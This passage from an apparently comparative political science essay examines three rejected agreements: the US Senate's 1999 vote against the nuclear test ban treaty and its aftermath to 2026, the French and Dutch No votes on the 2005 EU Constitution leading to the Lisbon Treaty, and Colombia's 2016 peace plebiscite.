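Kimball blamed the treaty's defeat on supporters' miscalculations, a president who campaigned too late, bitter partisanship and senators' ignorance of the subject. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Lugar's explanation of why he would vote no. He told the Senate that many of its members knew little about the treaty and that a process of many months had been cut to a few days. Chuck Hagel, another Republican who voted no, complained that senators were "trapped in a political swamp".

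Kyl's vote count weakens both accounts. He had the 34 senators he needed to block the treaty three weeks before the hearings, so neither the laboratory directors' testimony nor the short debate can explain why the treaty fell short of a two-thirds majority. The outcome is also hard to attribute to careful deliberation, because so many senators had committed themselves before any hearing. They had heard arguments about the treaty, but mostly from people who wanted it to fail.

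Party politics explains the refusal to postpone much better than it explains the votes against the treaty. Smith openly gave a partisan reason for insisting on a vote, and 62 senators would have preferred to wait. But a delay would not necessarily have led to approval. Even with Byrd's vote, supporters needed 18 more Republicans, at least three quarters of those who had signed the letter. Some signatories, such as John Warner of Virginia, opposed the treaty as written and only wanted to spare the country an embarrassing defeat. With more time and more conditions, the treaty would probably have won over several of them, but gaining 18 votes in 1999 seems unlikely.

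The terms of the treaty also made a large majority harder to reach. American negotiators had at first sought a right to leave after ten years, permission for some very small tests and easier rules for requesting inspections. Internationalist Republicans would have welcomed all three, but other governments strongly opposed them and the administration gave them up. In Putnam's terms, the changes most likely to win over more senators were outside the other countries' win-sets, as a binding target for China had been in the Kyoto talks. Because the ban was total and permanent, senators had to be surer of the monitoring and the stewardship programme than they would have needed to be for a treaty that expired after ten years.

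Public support for the treaty made little difference. The day after the vote, a panellist quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment* said 82 per cent of Americans wanted it ratified. The Democrats raised its defeat in the 2000 campaign, but other issues decided that election. Republican senators had more to fear from conservative activists, who cared strongly about stopping the treaty, than from the large majority who supported it but mostly did not vote on the issue.

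### The treaty after the vote

Within hours Clinton announced the United States would continue its moratorium on testing. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told foreign governments that the country would still meet its obligations as a signatory. Lott and Helms claimed the Senate had ended those obligations, but under American practice the president makes that decision. Clinton did not renounce his signature, as the Bush administration later did with the statute of the International Criminal Court. In 2011 Spring was still urging senators to ask President Obama to renounce the test ban signature.

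The US moratorium on nuclear testing began with a law that Congress passed in 1992. The law's prohibition on testing would end if another country tested after September 1996, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998. Since then, each president has decided whether to continue the moratorium.

At the event the day after the vote, several of the treaty's supporters predicted that Russia and China might resume testing, that India and Pakistan might test again, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, could unravel. Apart from some small secret tests that American officials allege, none of this has happened. North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. In January 2026 the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'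 *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (2026). Governments evidently had reasons not to test that did not depend on the Senate's vote. But a voluntary moratorium gives nobody the right to inspect a suspicious site.

The Senate has not voted on the treaty since. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes how later presidents handled it. Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010, and he used his influence to win approval for New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia, instead. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification and would resume testing only if the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it. Biden supported the treaty but did not press the Senate to reconsider it.

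In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, 35 have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Worldwide, 179 countries had ratified by September 2026.

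### American statements on testing since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, whose department would carry them out, quickly denied that the United States planned to resume nuclear testing. For several months officials did not make clear what the president had meant.

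On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear explosions. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) quotes him as saying that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. American officials dated one explosion to 22 June 2020. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* describes the technical evidence, a magnitude 2.76 seismic signal recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. If the explosion took place in direct contact with hard rock, its yield was about 10 tons. The yield could have been larger if China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

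China denies the accusation. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, says that the treaty's own monitoring organisation and independent scientists do not think the data prove the event was nuclear. The dispute gives both sides of the 1999 debate some support. A monitoring station detected a very small event, thousands of tons below the size of a normal weapon test, but nobody could prove what had caused it. An on-site inspection might have settled the question if the treaty had been in force.

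Officials have since suggested that any American tests would also be small. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, quoted in ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*, said that "equal basis" did not mean a return to huge atmospheric explosions, and that China and Russia had set the standard. In March, DiNanno told a Senate committee that Trump had assigned the Energy and Defence departments to test on that basis, according to The Washington Times (2026). Kimball cites an internal NNSA planning document from February that sets a goal of carrying out the president's directive before the end of 2028. That would fit the government's long-standing estimate that it would need two to three years to prepare a test.

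By late September 2026 the United States had not resumed nuclear test explosions. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites. The administration has not asked the Senate to reconsider the treaty, and has said it will not, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

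## The European Constitution in the French and Dutch referendums, 2005

In the spring of 2005, voters in France and the Netherlands, both founding members of the European Union, rejected the Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe, which all 25 member governments had signed. Every member state had to ratify the treaty, so either rejection was enough to stop it. Many French and Dutch voters expected a No to produce a better text, whereas US senators on both sides of the test ban vote understood that rejection meant carrying on without a test ban treaty. The French and Dutch governments later ratified most of the same content under another name, without holding another referendum.

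### How the Convention drafted the treaty

Diplomats and ministers had negotiated the EU's earlier treaties largely in private. In December 2001 national leaders used the Laeken Declaration to set up a more open process, the Convention on the Future of Europe. It met from February 2002 to July 2003 under Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, debating in public and posting its documents online. More than half of its 105 members came from national parliaments, and the rest represented governments, the European Parliament and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Governments then amended the Convention's draft and signed the Constitution in Rome on 29 October 2004.

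Besides replacing the existing treaties, the new text would have created a full-time president of the European Council, where national leaders meet, and an EU foreign minister. Most decisions would have needed the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, and fewer would have needed unanimity. The European Parliament would have had a say over more laws, and national parliaments could have objected formally to proposals they thought belonged at national level. A million citizens could have asked the Commission to propose a law. The treaty would also have made the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights legally binding and given official status to the flag and anthem.

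The longest part of the treaty, Part III, mostly restated rules on competition, trade and other policies that were already in force. Putting those rules in a "constitution" invited voters to judge them, although a No vote could not repeal them.

The Convention's openness helped bring about the referendums. *The Dutch Referendum* (Nijeboer, 2005) reports that campaigners for direct democracy lobbied at almost every session, and that 97 members and alternates signed a proposal for national votes on the treaty. Nijeboer worked for a Dutch group that took part in the campaign. Frans Timmermans, a Labour member of the Dutch parliament, was one of the signers, and he then proposed a referendum at home. But few ordinary voters followed the sessions in Brussels, and in 2005 most Dutch people still said they had too little information to decide.

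### Why the two countries held referendums

President Jacques Chirac could choose between a referendum and a vote in parliament, which would almost certainly have approved the treaty. In February 2005 the two chambers, sitting together, voted 730 to 66 for the constitutional changes that ratification required. But on 14 July 2004 Chirac had already announced that he would hold a referendum. He was under pressure to do so, as a poll described in EUobserver's *Majority of French want Constitution referendum* had found that 74 per cent of French people wanted a popular vote.

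Chirac also had party-political reasons for calling the referendum. Early polls gave the Yes side a lead of up to 20 points. He reportedly expected an easy win that would make him look like a capable statesman and weaken the opposition Socialists, who were divided over the treaty (Ruiz, Linsi and Jaupart, *Voter Disenchantment in the Aftermath of the 2005 EU Constitutional Referendum*, 2023).

The Dutch government did not want a referendum, and the country had not held a national one since 1797. Three members of parliament, from Labour, GreenLeft and the small liberal party D66, introduced a bill for one in May 2003. Whether it passed depended on the VVD, a larger and more conservative liberal party whose members disagreed about referendums. In September the Council of State, which advises parliament on bills, compared adopting the treaty to amending the Dutch constitution. An amendment requires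 an election before parliament can give it final approval, and the Council reasoned that for the treaty, a referendum could take the place of that election. In a government poll the same month, more than 80 per cent of respondents supported a referendum. The VVD then backed the bill.

The Dutch referendum was only advisory, so the parties had to say which results they would accept. Labour promised to follow the outcome if turnout reached 30 per cent. The Christian Democrats set the same turnout condition and said they would reject the treaty only if at least 60 per cent of voters opposed it. The result met both conditions, the second only narrowly.

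### The French campaign

In a ballot of Socialist party members in December 2004, 59 per cent endorsed the treaty. Laurent Fabius, a former prime minister, campaigned against it anyway. The Socialists split, as Chirac had hoped, but this helped the No side. In Ipsos exit polls, 56 per cent of Socialist supporters said they had voted No, according to *29th May 2005, a devastated landscape* (Deloy and Levy 2005), an analysis for the pro-European Robert Schuman Foundation.

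Opponents on the left described the treaty as a free-market project that threatened the French welfare state. Their best example was the services directive, which the treaty did not mention. The Dutch commissioner Frits Bolkestein had proposed it separately to let companies sell services more freely across the EU. Startin and Krouwel, in *Euroscepticism Re-galvanized* (2013), describe how No campaigners from across the political spectrum used the directive to warn of a "Polish plumber" who would undercut French tradesmen. France had high unemployment, and ten mostly poorer countries had joined the EU the year before without any French vote on their admission.

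Turkey's possible membership of the EU was another issue separate from the constitution. EU leaders had agreed in December 2004 to open membership talks with Turkey, and opponents on the right, including Jean-Marie Le Pen's National Front, made this a reason to vote No. The French parliament had tried to keep the two issues apart. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the constitutional changes of 2005 made referendums compulsory for future enlargements, so voters would have had a later chance to reject Turkey's membership.

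Opponents also promised that France could reject this treaty and get a better one. Among No voters, 39 per cent told Ipsos that they had voted partly to allow a renegotiation, and another poll found 35 per cent. These voters were comparing the treaty with a hypothetical one that would protect workers better, whereas voters in Putnam's model compare it with no agreement. Deloy and Levy object that the No side had offered no alternative text, apart from Fabius's proposal to remove Part III, most of which would have stayed in force under the old treaties anyway. But voters had some reason for hope, because other governments had granted Denmark exemptions after Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992.

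### The Dutch campaign

About 85 per cent of Dutch members of parliament supported the treaty, and their parties seem to have assumed that voters would follow. Most of these parties began campaigning only after the first week of May. The Socialist Party, a left-wing rival of Labour, had started earlier, with a simpler message about keeping control of the country. One of its posters showed a map of Europe on which the Netherlands had disappeared into the North Sea. The anti-immigration politician Geert Wilders and two small Protestant parties also opposed the treaty.

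The government's warnings probably hurt the Yes campaign. The justice minister predicted war in Europe if the Dutch voted No, and the economy minister predicted an economic crisis. One member of the European Parliament had to withdraw a television commercial that showed images of Auschwitz. The Yes side was still ahead in polls in March but fell behind in April. On 30 April, a director of the Dutch central bank said that the guilder had been undervalued by 5 to 10 per cent when the Netherlands adopted the euro, which confirmed many people's suspicion that the new currency had made them poorer.

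In mid-May the Dutch government broke its promise not to spend public money on persuading voters and put €3.5 million into the Yes campaign. An independent commission had already given each side €400,000, so the Yes side had almost ten times as much public money as the No side, but it lost by 23 points.

### The results in four countries

In France, 54.7 per cent voted No on 29 May, on a turnout of just over 69 per cent. Early reports differed slightly; *The Future of the European Constitution* (Miller 2005), a briefing for the British parliament, put the No vote at 54.9 per cent and turnout at 69.7 per cent. Three days after the French vote, 61.5 per cent of Dutch voters said No, on a turnout of 63.3 per cent, compared with only 39 per cent in the European Parliament election a year earlier.

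Two other countries voted Yes. In Spain, 76.7 per cent supported the treaty on 20 February, though only about 42 per cent of the electorate turned out. Luxembourg went ahead with its referendum on 10 July, after the two rejections, and 56.5 per cent voted Yes, according to Eurobarometer's *La Constitution européenne* (2005). The official counts from all four countries add up to about 27 million Yes votes and 23 million No votes. Some members of the European Parliament had wanted a single referendum for the whole EU. Under that rule, these four countries together would have approved the treaty, though people might have voted differently in such a referendum.

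### The reasons voters gave

The European Commission paid polling companies to conduct Flash Eurobarometer telephone surveys immediately after the French and Dutch votes. Its report on France, *La Constitution européenne* (2005), covers 2,015 registered voters interviewed on 30 and 31 May. Its report on the Netherlands, *The European Constitution* (2005), covers 2,000 interviewed between 2 and 4 June. Interviewers asked No voters for all their reasons without offering a list. The answers were very different in the two countries.

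| Reason for voting No | France (% of No voters) | Netherlands (% of No voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad effects on jobs | 31 | 7 |
| Weak economy or too much unemployment | 26 | 5 |
| Text too liberal economically | 19 | 5 |
| Opposition to the government, president or certain parties | 18 | 14 |
| Not enough "social Europe" | 16 | 2 |
| Text too complex | 12 | 5 |
| Turkey's possible membership | 6 | 3 |
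| Loss of national sovereignty | 5 | 19 |
| Lack of information | 5 | 32 |
| Europe too expensive | not reported | 13 |

"Liberal" here means favouring free markets, as it usually does in Europe. French No voters worried mainly about work and welfare. In the Netherlands, 67 per cent of all respondents said the debate had begun too late, and No voters most often complained that they knew too little about the treaty. They also worried about sovereignty and the cost of membership, since the Netherlands paid more per person into the EU budget than any other country.

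Yes voters in the two countries gave more similar reasons than No voters did. The most common reason in both was that the treaty was needed for European integration to continue, which 39 per cent of French and 24 per cent of Dutch Yes voters mentioned. French Yes voters also cited strengthening France's role (12 per cent) and standing up to the United States (11 per cent). Dutch Yes voters cited a European identity and their country's influence (13 per cent each).

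The reasons voters gave depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question. Ipsos showed French No voters a list of possible reasons, and 35 per cent chose opposition to Turkish membership, which only 6 per cent had raised unprompted in the Commission's survey. A Dutch poll that also seems to have used a list found that 62 per cent thought the country paid too much to the EU, against 13 per cent in the table. People answer an open question with what first comes to mind, but when shown a list they also choose reasons they agree with once they see them. A low score in the table therefore does not show that a reason was unimportant.

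### Whether voters judged the government or the treaty

Political scientists call it second-order voting when people use a referendum to judge the government instead of answering the question on the ballot. Deloy and Levy interpreted the French result this way, citing the Ipsos poll, in which 52 per cent of No voters gave discontent with the country's economic and social situation as a reason. They also compared 2005 with 1992, when a Socialist president asked voters to approve the Maastricht Treaty. Between the two referendums, the Yes vote fell by 35 points among Socialists and rose by 45 points among supporters of Chirac's party. Chirac's government was also unpopular, and he replaced his prime minister two days after the 2005 vote.

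This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a voter unhappy about unemployment may want to punish the government or may believe that the treaty would lead to more job losses. Ipsos also offered opposition to the government and to Chirac as an explicit answer, and only 24 per cent of No voters chose it. The swing on the left could reflect dislike of Chirac, but it could also reflect a sincere objection to the treaty's economics, which had not been the focus of the 1992 debate.

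Hobolt and Brouard (2011), in *Contesting the European Union?*, examined media coverage and survey data from France and the Netherlands. They concluded that voters acted more on concerns about specific issues than on general dissatisfaction with the EU or their governments. They argued that the campaigns mattered because constant coverage of a subject primed voters to give their attitudes about it more weight.

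*Regarding the Dutch 'Nee' to the European Constitution* (Lubbers, 2008) is the most detailed Dutch test. Lubbers analysed 816 native Dutch voters among the 1,164 people who completed a survey in late 2005 and early 2006. He compared three kinds of motive: fear for national identity, economic costs and benefits, and trust in politicians and institutions. Within each, he separated attitudes to the EU from general attitudes, including views of Dutch politics. Views of the EU explained the most, but views of domestic politics also had a strong effect. The best single predictor of a No vote was the belief that the EU threatened Dutch culture. Economic motives mattered less. People also tended to follow the party they supported, whatever their own attitudes.

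Lubbers questioned people months after the vote, when some may have adjusted their opinions to fit how they had voted. A panel survey reduces this problem by interviewing the same people more than once. Startin and Krouwel summarise a study by Schuck and de Vreese (2008) that used panel data and reached a similar conclusion. Dutch voters who were already sceptical of the EU were the most likely to vote No, and disapproval of the government added to the No vote but was not its main cause.

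These studies make a purely second-order explanation of the Dutch vote implausible, but voters' opinions of the EU were not the same as their opinions of the treaty. In the Commission's surveys, only 20 per cent of French No voters and 21 per cent of Dutch ones said their view of the Constitution itself had been decisive. Nijeboer suggests that the Dutch voted on everything at once because they had never had a vote on the euro or on enlargement and could not demand one. Austin, Annan and colleagues (2006), in *Reform in Europe after the 2005 Referendums*, likewise argued that the Constitution was only one of many issues on which both electorates had expressed a view.

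Most No voters did not want to leave the EU. In surveys, 83 per cent of them in France and 78 per cent in the Netherlands called their country's membership a good thing. Two thirds of French No voters agreed that European integration needed a constitution. But No voters in the two countries wanted different changes. Many in France wanted an EU that did more to protect workers, while many in the Netherlands wanted it to cost less and take fewer decisions. Negotiators would have struggled to write a text that pleased both groups, even if every voter had judged the treaty only on its contents.

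### From the Constitution to the Lisbon Treaty

The treaty's drafters had provided that if four fifths of the states had ratified after two years and others had run into difficulties, national leaders would discuss what to do, though the treaty still could not take effect unless every state ratified it. The British government suspended its own ratification bill on 6 June 2005, and the leaders soon agreed on a "period of reflection". By early 2007 the EU had 27 member states. Eighteen of them had completed or nearly completed ratification, and their governments did not want to start again.

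A later survey found that most French people were open to a new attempt. According to The Irish Times' *Most French favour an EU constitution*, 39 per cent wanted the text renegotiated, 35 per cent wanted to use it as the basis for a new constitution, 12 per cent wanted to drop the idea, and 9 per cent wanted another vote on the same text.

In the 2007 presidential election, Nicolas Sarkozy said openly that he would send a simplified treaty to parliament, while his Socialist opponent, Ségolène Royal, promised a referendum. Sarkozy won in May. EU leaders agreed on an outline within weeks and signed the Lisbon Treaty in December.

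The Lisbon Treaty kept the president of the European Council, the voting rule, the binding charter, the citizens' initiative and the extra powers for parliaments. The foreign minister became a "High Representative" with much the same job. The treaty dropped the word "constitution", the flag and the anthem, and amended the existing treaties instead of replacing them. Ruiz and colleagues judge that most of the rejected content survived. Giscard d'Estaing himself wrote in *Le Monde* in October 2007 that the institutional proposals were the same and that the lawyers had only rearranged them.

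The leaders made some concessions. At Sarkozy's request, they removed "free and undistorted competition" from the list of the EU's objectives, though a protocol kept the underlying rule. The Dutch government obtained more time and a stronger procedure for national parliaments to object to EU proposals. It had already negotiated a lower contribution to the EU budget in December 2005. The Dutch complaints about cost and control therefore had more effect than the French complaints about the market.

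### Why only Ireland voted on Lisbon

Governments said that a treaty amending earlier ones did not need a referendum, and most states had approved such treaties in parliament before. The Dutch Council of State, whose advice had helped bring about the 2005 vote, accepted that the new treaty lacked the features that had made the old one resemble a constitution. Governments also knew that they might lose an optional referendum, and that one rejection would again stop the treaty for all 27 states. The French parliament approved the treaty on 7 February 2008, with support from many Socialists, and the Dutch parliament followed that summer.

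Ireland could not avoid a vote, because a 1987 ruling by its Supreme Court meant that significant changes to the EU treaties required amending the Irish constitution, which can only be done by referendum. On 12 June 2008, 53.4 per cent voted No on a turnout of 53 per cent. As in the Netherlands, many No voters said they did not know enough about the treaty. Others feared that Ireland would lose its seat on the Commission, or that the EU would interfere with its low company tax, its military neutrality or its ban on abortion.

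The other governments responded to these fears one by one. They agreed that every country would keep a commissioner, although the treaty had allowed for a smaller Commission. They also adopted legally binding guarantees that the treaty did not affect Irish tax rates, neutrality or the constitutional protection of the right to life. Ruiz and colleagues count this as a renegotiation, but the treaty's text did not change, so the other countries did not have to ratify it again. Apart from the promise of a commissioner, the guarantees mostly confirmed what the treaty already meant.

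On 2 October 2009, 67.1 per cent of Irish voters said Yes, on a higher turnout of 59 per cent. The guarantees probably helped, since they answered objections that opponents had used in 2008. But Ireland had also fallen into a severe banking crisis between the two votes, which made EU membership seem more valuable and a second No more dangerous. It is impossible to tell from the result alone how much each factor mattered. The Lisbon Treaty entered into force on 1 December 2009.

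### The charge that Lisbon cost the EU legitimacy

Critics on the left and right called the French ratification a betrayal of the 2005 vote. Ruiz and colleagues looked for damage in the election results of about 36,000 French municipalities. They compared places that had voted No by different margins, allowing for income, education, unemployment and earlier voting patterns. Where the No vote had been 10 points higher, turnout in the 2009 European election was about 0.6 points lower. The gap shrank to 0.25 points in 2014 and had disappeared by 2019. Voters in these places also cast more blank votes. The far left and far right together did about 2 points better there in 2009 and 3 points better in 2014.

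The study shows that places that rejected the treaty later became somewhat more alienated from mainstream politics, but it is less convincing on the cause. Some of the differences appeared in the elections of spring 2007, before the Lisbon Treaty existed. Satisfaction with French democracy fell most sharply in 2005 and 2006, and fell twice as far in regions that had voted No as in those that had voted Yes. Ruiz and colleagues reply that voters could already see their government preparing to bypass the result. But the same discontent that produced a No vote could also have led people to abstain later. Ratification also applied to every French municipality, so the study could not compare them with any where the government respected the vote.

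Dutch politics is another reason for caution. In the 2006 election, while the Dutch No was still in effect, the Socialist Party rose from 6.3 to 16.6 per cent of the vote and Wilders's new party won 5.9 per cent. Startin and Krouwel think the referendum itself strengthened these parties by giving them a platform. The French referendum may have produced some of the gains that Ruiz and colleagues found in France in the same way.

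Sarkozy told voters what he would do and won, but a presidential election settles many questions at once, so a vote for him was weak evidence that someone accepted the treaty. Surveys had shown that most French people wanted some kind of new text, but they never had a chance to say whether Lisbon was different enough from the old one. The Irish government asked its voters again. Critics accused it of repeating the question until it got the answer it wanted, but opponents could campaign and vote a second time, and the changes addressed objections that voters had raised.

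The effect on the EU's own standing is harder to find. In the surveys that Ruiz and colleagues used, satisfaction with democracy in the EU moved much less than satisfaction with democracy in France, which suggests that people mainly blamed their own politicians. The Lisbon Treaty is still in force, and no French or Dutch government has tried to withdraw from it. Yet in 2025 the French think tank Terra Nova, in *France and « Europe » 20 years after the « no »*, still described the 2005 vote as a divisive landmark in public debate.

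## The Colombian peace plebiscite, 2016

On 2 October 2016, Colombian voters narrowly rejected a peace agreement that their government had signed with the FARC guerrillas six days earlier. By the end of November, the two sides had revised the text and Congress had approved it without a second referendum. After the French and Dutch rejections, EU leaders had taken more than two years to reach the Lisbon Treaty. The revised Colombian agreement has since outlasted one president from the party that opposed it and now faces another critic, so the case is also a test of whether an agreement can last after voters reject it.

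### What the agreement promised

The FARC had fought the Colombian state since 1964. Other guerrilla groups and right-wing paramilitaries fought in the same war, which killed about 220,000 people and drove almost six million from their homes, according to *Why oppose a peace agreement?* (Muñoz Fuerte 2018). Formal talks between the government and the FARC began in 2012, and the negotiators finished a 297-page text on 24 August 2016.

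Under the agreement, the FARC would gather its fighters in camps, give up its weapons under United Nations supervision and leave the drug trade. Former fighters without a job would receive 90 per cent of the minimum wage for up to two years. A special court would try crimes that either side committed during the war. WOLA's *How the Colombian peace deal fell apart* explains that guerrillas who confessed would mostly avoid prison. They would instead spend five to eight years under restrictions on their movement, doing work such as clearing mines.

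The FARC would also become a political party, with five guaranteed seats in each chamber of Congress for two terms. Its leaders had reason to want guarantees, because assassins, most of them right-wing paramilitaries, had killed thousands of members of a party the FARC founded in the 1980s. The government promised to distribute 3 million hectares to rural people with little or no land, and to give legal title to those already occupying another 7 million.

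### Why Santos held a vote he did not need

President Juan Manuel Santos could have asked Congress, where most parties supported the talks, to approve the agreement. Instead, in January 2013, before the negotiators had settled any chapter, he proposed a popular vote. *The Colombian Paradox* (Matanock and García-Sánchez, 2017) links this choice to his quarrel with his predecessor, Álvaro Uribe. Santos had been defence minister while Uribe's government badly weakened the FARC. Uribe broke with him over the decision to negotiate, then founded a party, Centro Democrático, to oppose him.

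A Yes vote would have given Santos an answer to Uribe that a vote in Congress could not. Santos also hoped it would keep the agreement out of later political disputes, according to *Opposition Support and the Experience of Violence Explain Colombian Peace Referendum Results* (Dávalos, Morales and colleagues, 2018). Uribe called the plebiscite plan an electoral ploy. The FARC would have preferred an elected assembly with the power to change the constitution.

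Matanock and García-Sánchez found that fewer than a fifth of peace settlements over four decades were put to a popular vote, and most of those votes concerned territory. Voters in Northern Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in 1998, but a year later Guatemalans rejected constitutional changes meant to settle their civil war. In *El plebiscito y los desafíos políticos de consolidar la paz negociada*, Botero (2017) considers such votes an unnecessary gamble, because peace agreements usually contain unpopular concessions such as reduced sentences. By choosing to hold a plebiscite, Santos made his own win-set smaller, in Putnam's terms.

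Congress also changed the rules for the vote. A plebiscite normally needed half the electorate to take part, a turnout that many Colombian elections don't reach. This time Yes only had to beat No and win the votes of 13 per cent of the electorate, or about 4.5 million people. Opponents could no longer defeat the agreement by staying at home, but this gave them a reason to vote.

### The campaign and the result

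Voters had five and a half weeks between the final text and the vote. The negotiators had announced their results in stages but kept the discussions secret to protect them from sabotage, so false rumours were hard to disprove. Botero adds that the government delayed its campaign to wait for a Constitutional Court ruling, while the No side was already mobilising. Basset (2018) points out in *Claves del rechazo del plebiscito para la paz en Colombia* that the benefits for former fighters dominated the campaign because they were the last topic the negotiators settled.

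Polls gave Yes between 55 and 66 per cent, but 50.2 per cent voted No, a margin of 53,894 votes out of almost 13 million. Yes easily passed the new threshold with 6.4 million votes, but only 37.4 per cent of the electorate took part. *Voting for Peace* (Álvarez-Vanegas, Garzón-Vergara and Bernal 2016) reports that this was the lowest turnout in a national vote for 22 years. Yes did best in the poor, remote regions that had suffered most from the war, and No did best in the more prosperous centre of the country. Among the big cities, Bogotá voted 56 per cent Yes and Medellín 63 per cent No.

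With a margin this small, anything that moved 27,000 people from Yes to No could have decided the result, so almost every explanation of the defeat is true in a weak sense. A more useful question is why the Yes side did not win by the wide margin the polls had predicted.

### Party loyalty

Dávalos and colleagues modelled the Yes vote in 860 municipalities, using data on earlier elections, violence and the regional economy. Support for Uribe's party, Centro Democrático, was by far the strongest predictor. Where the party had done 10 points better in the 2014 presidential election, Yes did about 6 points worse. Yes did only about 2 points better where there were ten times as many victims of violence per head. It also did worse where regional unemployment was higher, but that estimate is imprecise because the model covered only 24 regions.

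The finding about Uribe's party is less informative than it seems, because the 2014 election was largely about the peace talks. Uribe's candidate, Óscar Iván Zuluaga, questioned the talks and lost the run-off to Santos by 45 per cent to 51. In the model, places that voted for Zuluaga in 2014 tended to vote against the agreement in 2016, but this doesn't establish whether people followed Uribe's advice or supported him because they already hated the FARC.

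Old loyalties alone also cannot explain why Santos won in 2014 and lost in 2016. Basset compared the two results place by place. Yes received about 1.5 million fewer votes than Santos had in 2014, while No received only about half a million fewer than Zuluaga had.

The No side also gained votes in some places where Uribe's party had been weak, especially medium-sized cities, poor suburbs and the poorest districts of Bogotá. Basset suggests that people there expected the government's money and attention to go to the countryside, although many refugees from the war had settled among them. Voting maps cannot show why people voted as they did, and Basset offers this as a hypothesis to test in interviews.

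### Whether the vote deepened the division

Matanock and García-Sánchez argue that the plebiscite deepened the division among political leaders that it was meant to overcome. They used twelve national surveys from 2004 to 2016, each with about 1,500 face-to-face interviews. Before Santos and Uribe fell out in 2011, well over 60 per cent of Colombians preferred a negotiated end to the war. Support then dropped to between 55 and 58 per cent. By 2014, only 41 per cent of people in Uribe's camp supported negotiation, compared with 73 per cent of everyone else.

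National support fell before the negotiators published any terms in 2013, which suggests that people were taking their cue from politicians. But the large gap between the camps appeared only after the first terms were public. The surveys also sorted people by their vote in the previous presidential election, so each camp's membership changed over time. By 2016 support had risen again in both camps, to 53 and 81 per cent, and the gap had narrowed slightly. The surveys are good evidence that divided leaders produced divided voters, but weak evidence that holding a vote made the division worse.

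The article also reports an experiment that Matanock ran with Natalia Garbiras-Díaz in the areas most affected by the war. Interviewers described a proposal to give those areas more political representation, and 44.4 per cent of respondents supported it. When interviewers added that the FARC had endorsed the proposal, support fell to 31 per cent, even though the respondents stood to benefit. The experiment tested only one proposal, but the other side endorses every negotiated agreement, and opponents can always point to that endorsement.

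Matanock and García-Sánchez conclude that governments should win over the main political factions and then seek approval from a legislature. If there must be a popular vote, they suggest limiting it to the regions that suffered most. Most of those regions voted Yes in 2016, but if only they had voted, opponents could have objected that the government was choosing its electorate.

### Which armed group had harmed a community

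Early studies disagreed about how violence affected the vote, partly because they counted all violence together. *Who Shot the Bullets?* (Kreiman and Masullo, 2020) separated attacks by the FARC from attacks by paramilitaries and their criminal successor groups. It compared municipalities within the same region, using attacks between 1988 and 2010, and controlled for poverty, coca growing and the 2014 vote for Santos. The total number of attacks made no difference to the result. But municipalities were more likely to vote Yes if the FARC had attacked them more often, and more likely to vote No if paramilitaries had.

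Both effects were modest. A doubling of FARC attacks was associated with a Yes vote about 0.7 percentage points higher, and a doubling of paramilitary attacks with one about 0.9 points lower. (Kreiman and Masullo misread a coefficient on a logarithmic scale when they attribute more than a point to a 1 per cent rise in attacks.) In the same model, a vote share for Santos 10 points higher in 2014 was associated with a Yes vote almost 6 points higher.

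Their explanation is that people voted for their own safety. Peace with the FARC would protect its victims, but it would not stop the paramilitaries' successors, who opposed the agreement and might punish a town for supporting it. In Bojayá, where a FARC mortar bomb had killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, 95.7 per cent voted Yes. In Apartadó, where a successor group was still extorting and killing people, only slightly more than half voted Yes.

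This reasoning is hard to confirm from local results. In the town of Ocaña, for example, about 30 per cent voted Yes. Kreiman and Masullo cite a local leader who said that paramilitary successors had influenced the vote with threats, but Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues think that kidnapping and extortion by the FARC had turned people there against the agreement. They also argue that some communities with a strong FARC presence voted Yes because the group had built social support there. Kreiman and Masullo tried to rule out this explanation by controlling for left-wing voting in earlier decades, and their results held, but old election results are an imperfect measure of sympathy for an armed group.

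### Leniency, an unpopular president and "gender ideology"

Many Colombians objected to the agreement's terms. In a 2016 survey that Matanock and García-Sánchez cite, about 80 per cent supported land reform, but only 13 per cent of people in Uribe's camp, and 35 per cent of others, wanted to let the FARC take part in politics. Even fewer wanted it to form a party. So Uribe's campaign said little about land and a great deal about punishment and seats in Congress. These objections were widespread before the campaign began, so they help explain why a country that favoured negotiation rejected the resulting agreement.

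Santos was also a poor advocate for the agreement. His approval rating was 29 per cent at the time of the vote, against 52 per cent for Uribe, and one of the No side's slogans was "No + Santos" (no more Santos). Muñoz Fuerte analysed a survey taken in Bogotá and online before the vote, and found that people who trusted the government and its institutions were more likely to support the agreement. This correlation does not prove that voters used the plebiscite to punish the president, because some people will have distrusted him over the talks, which were his most important policy.

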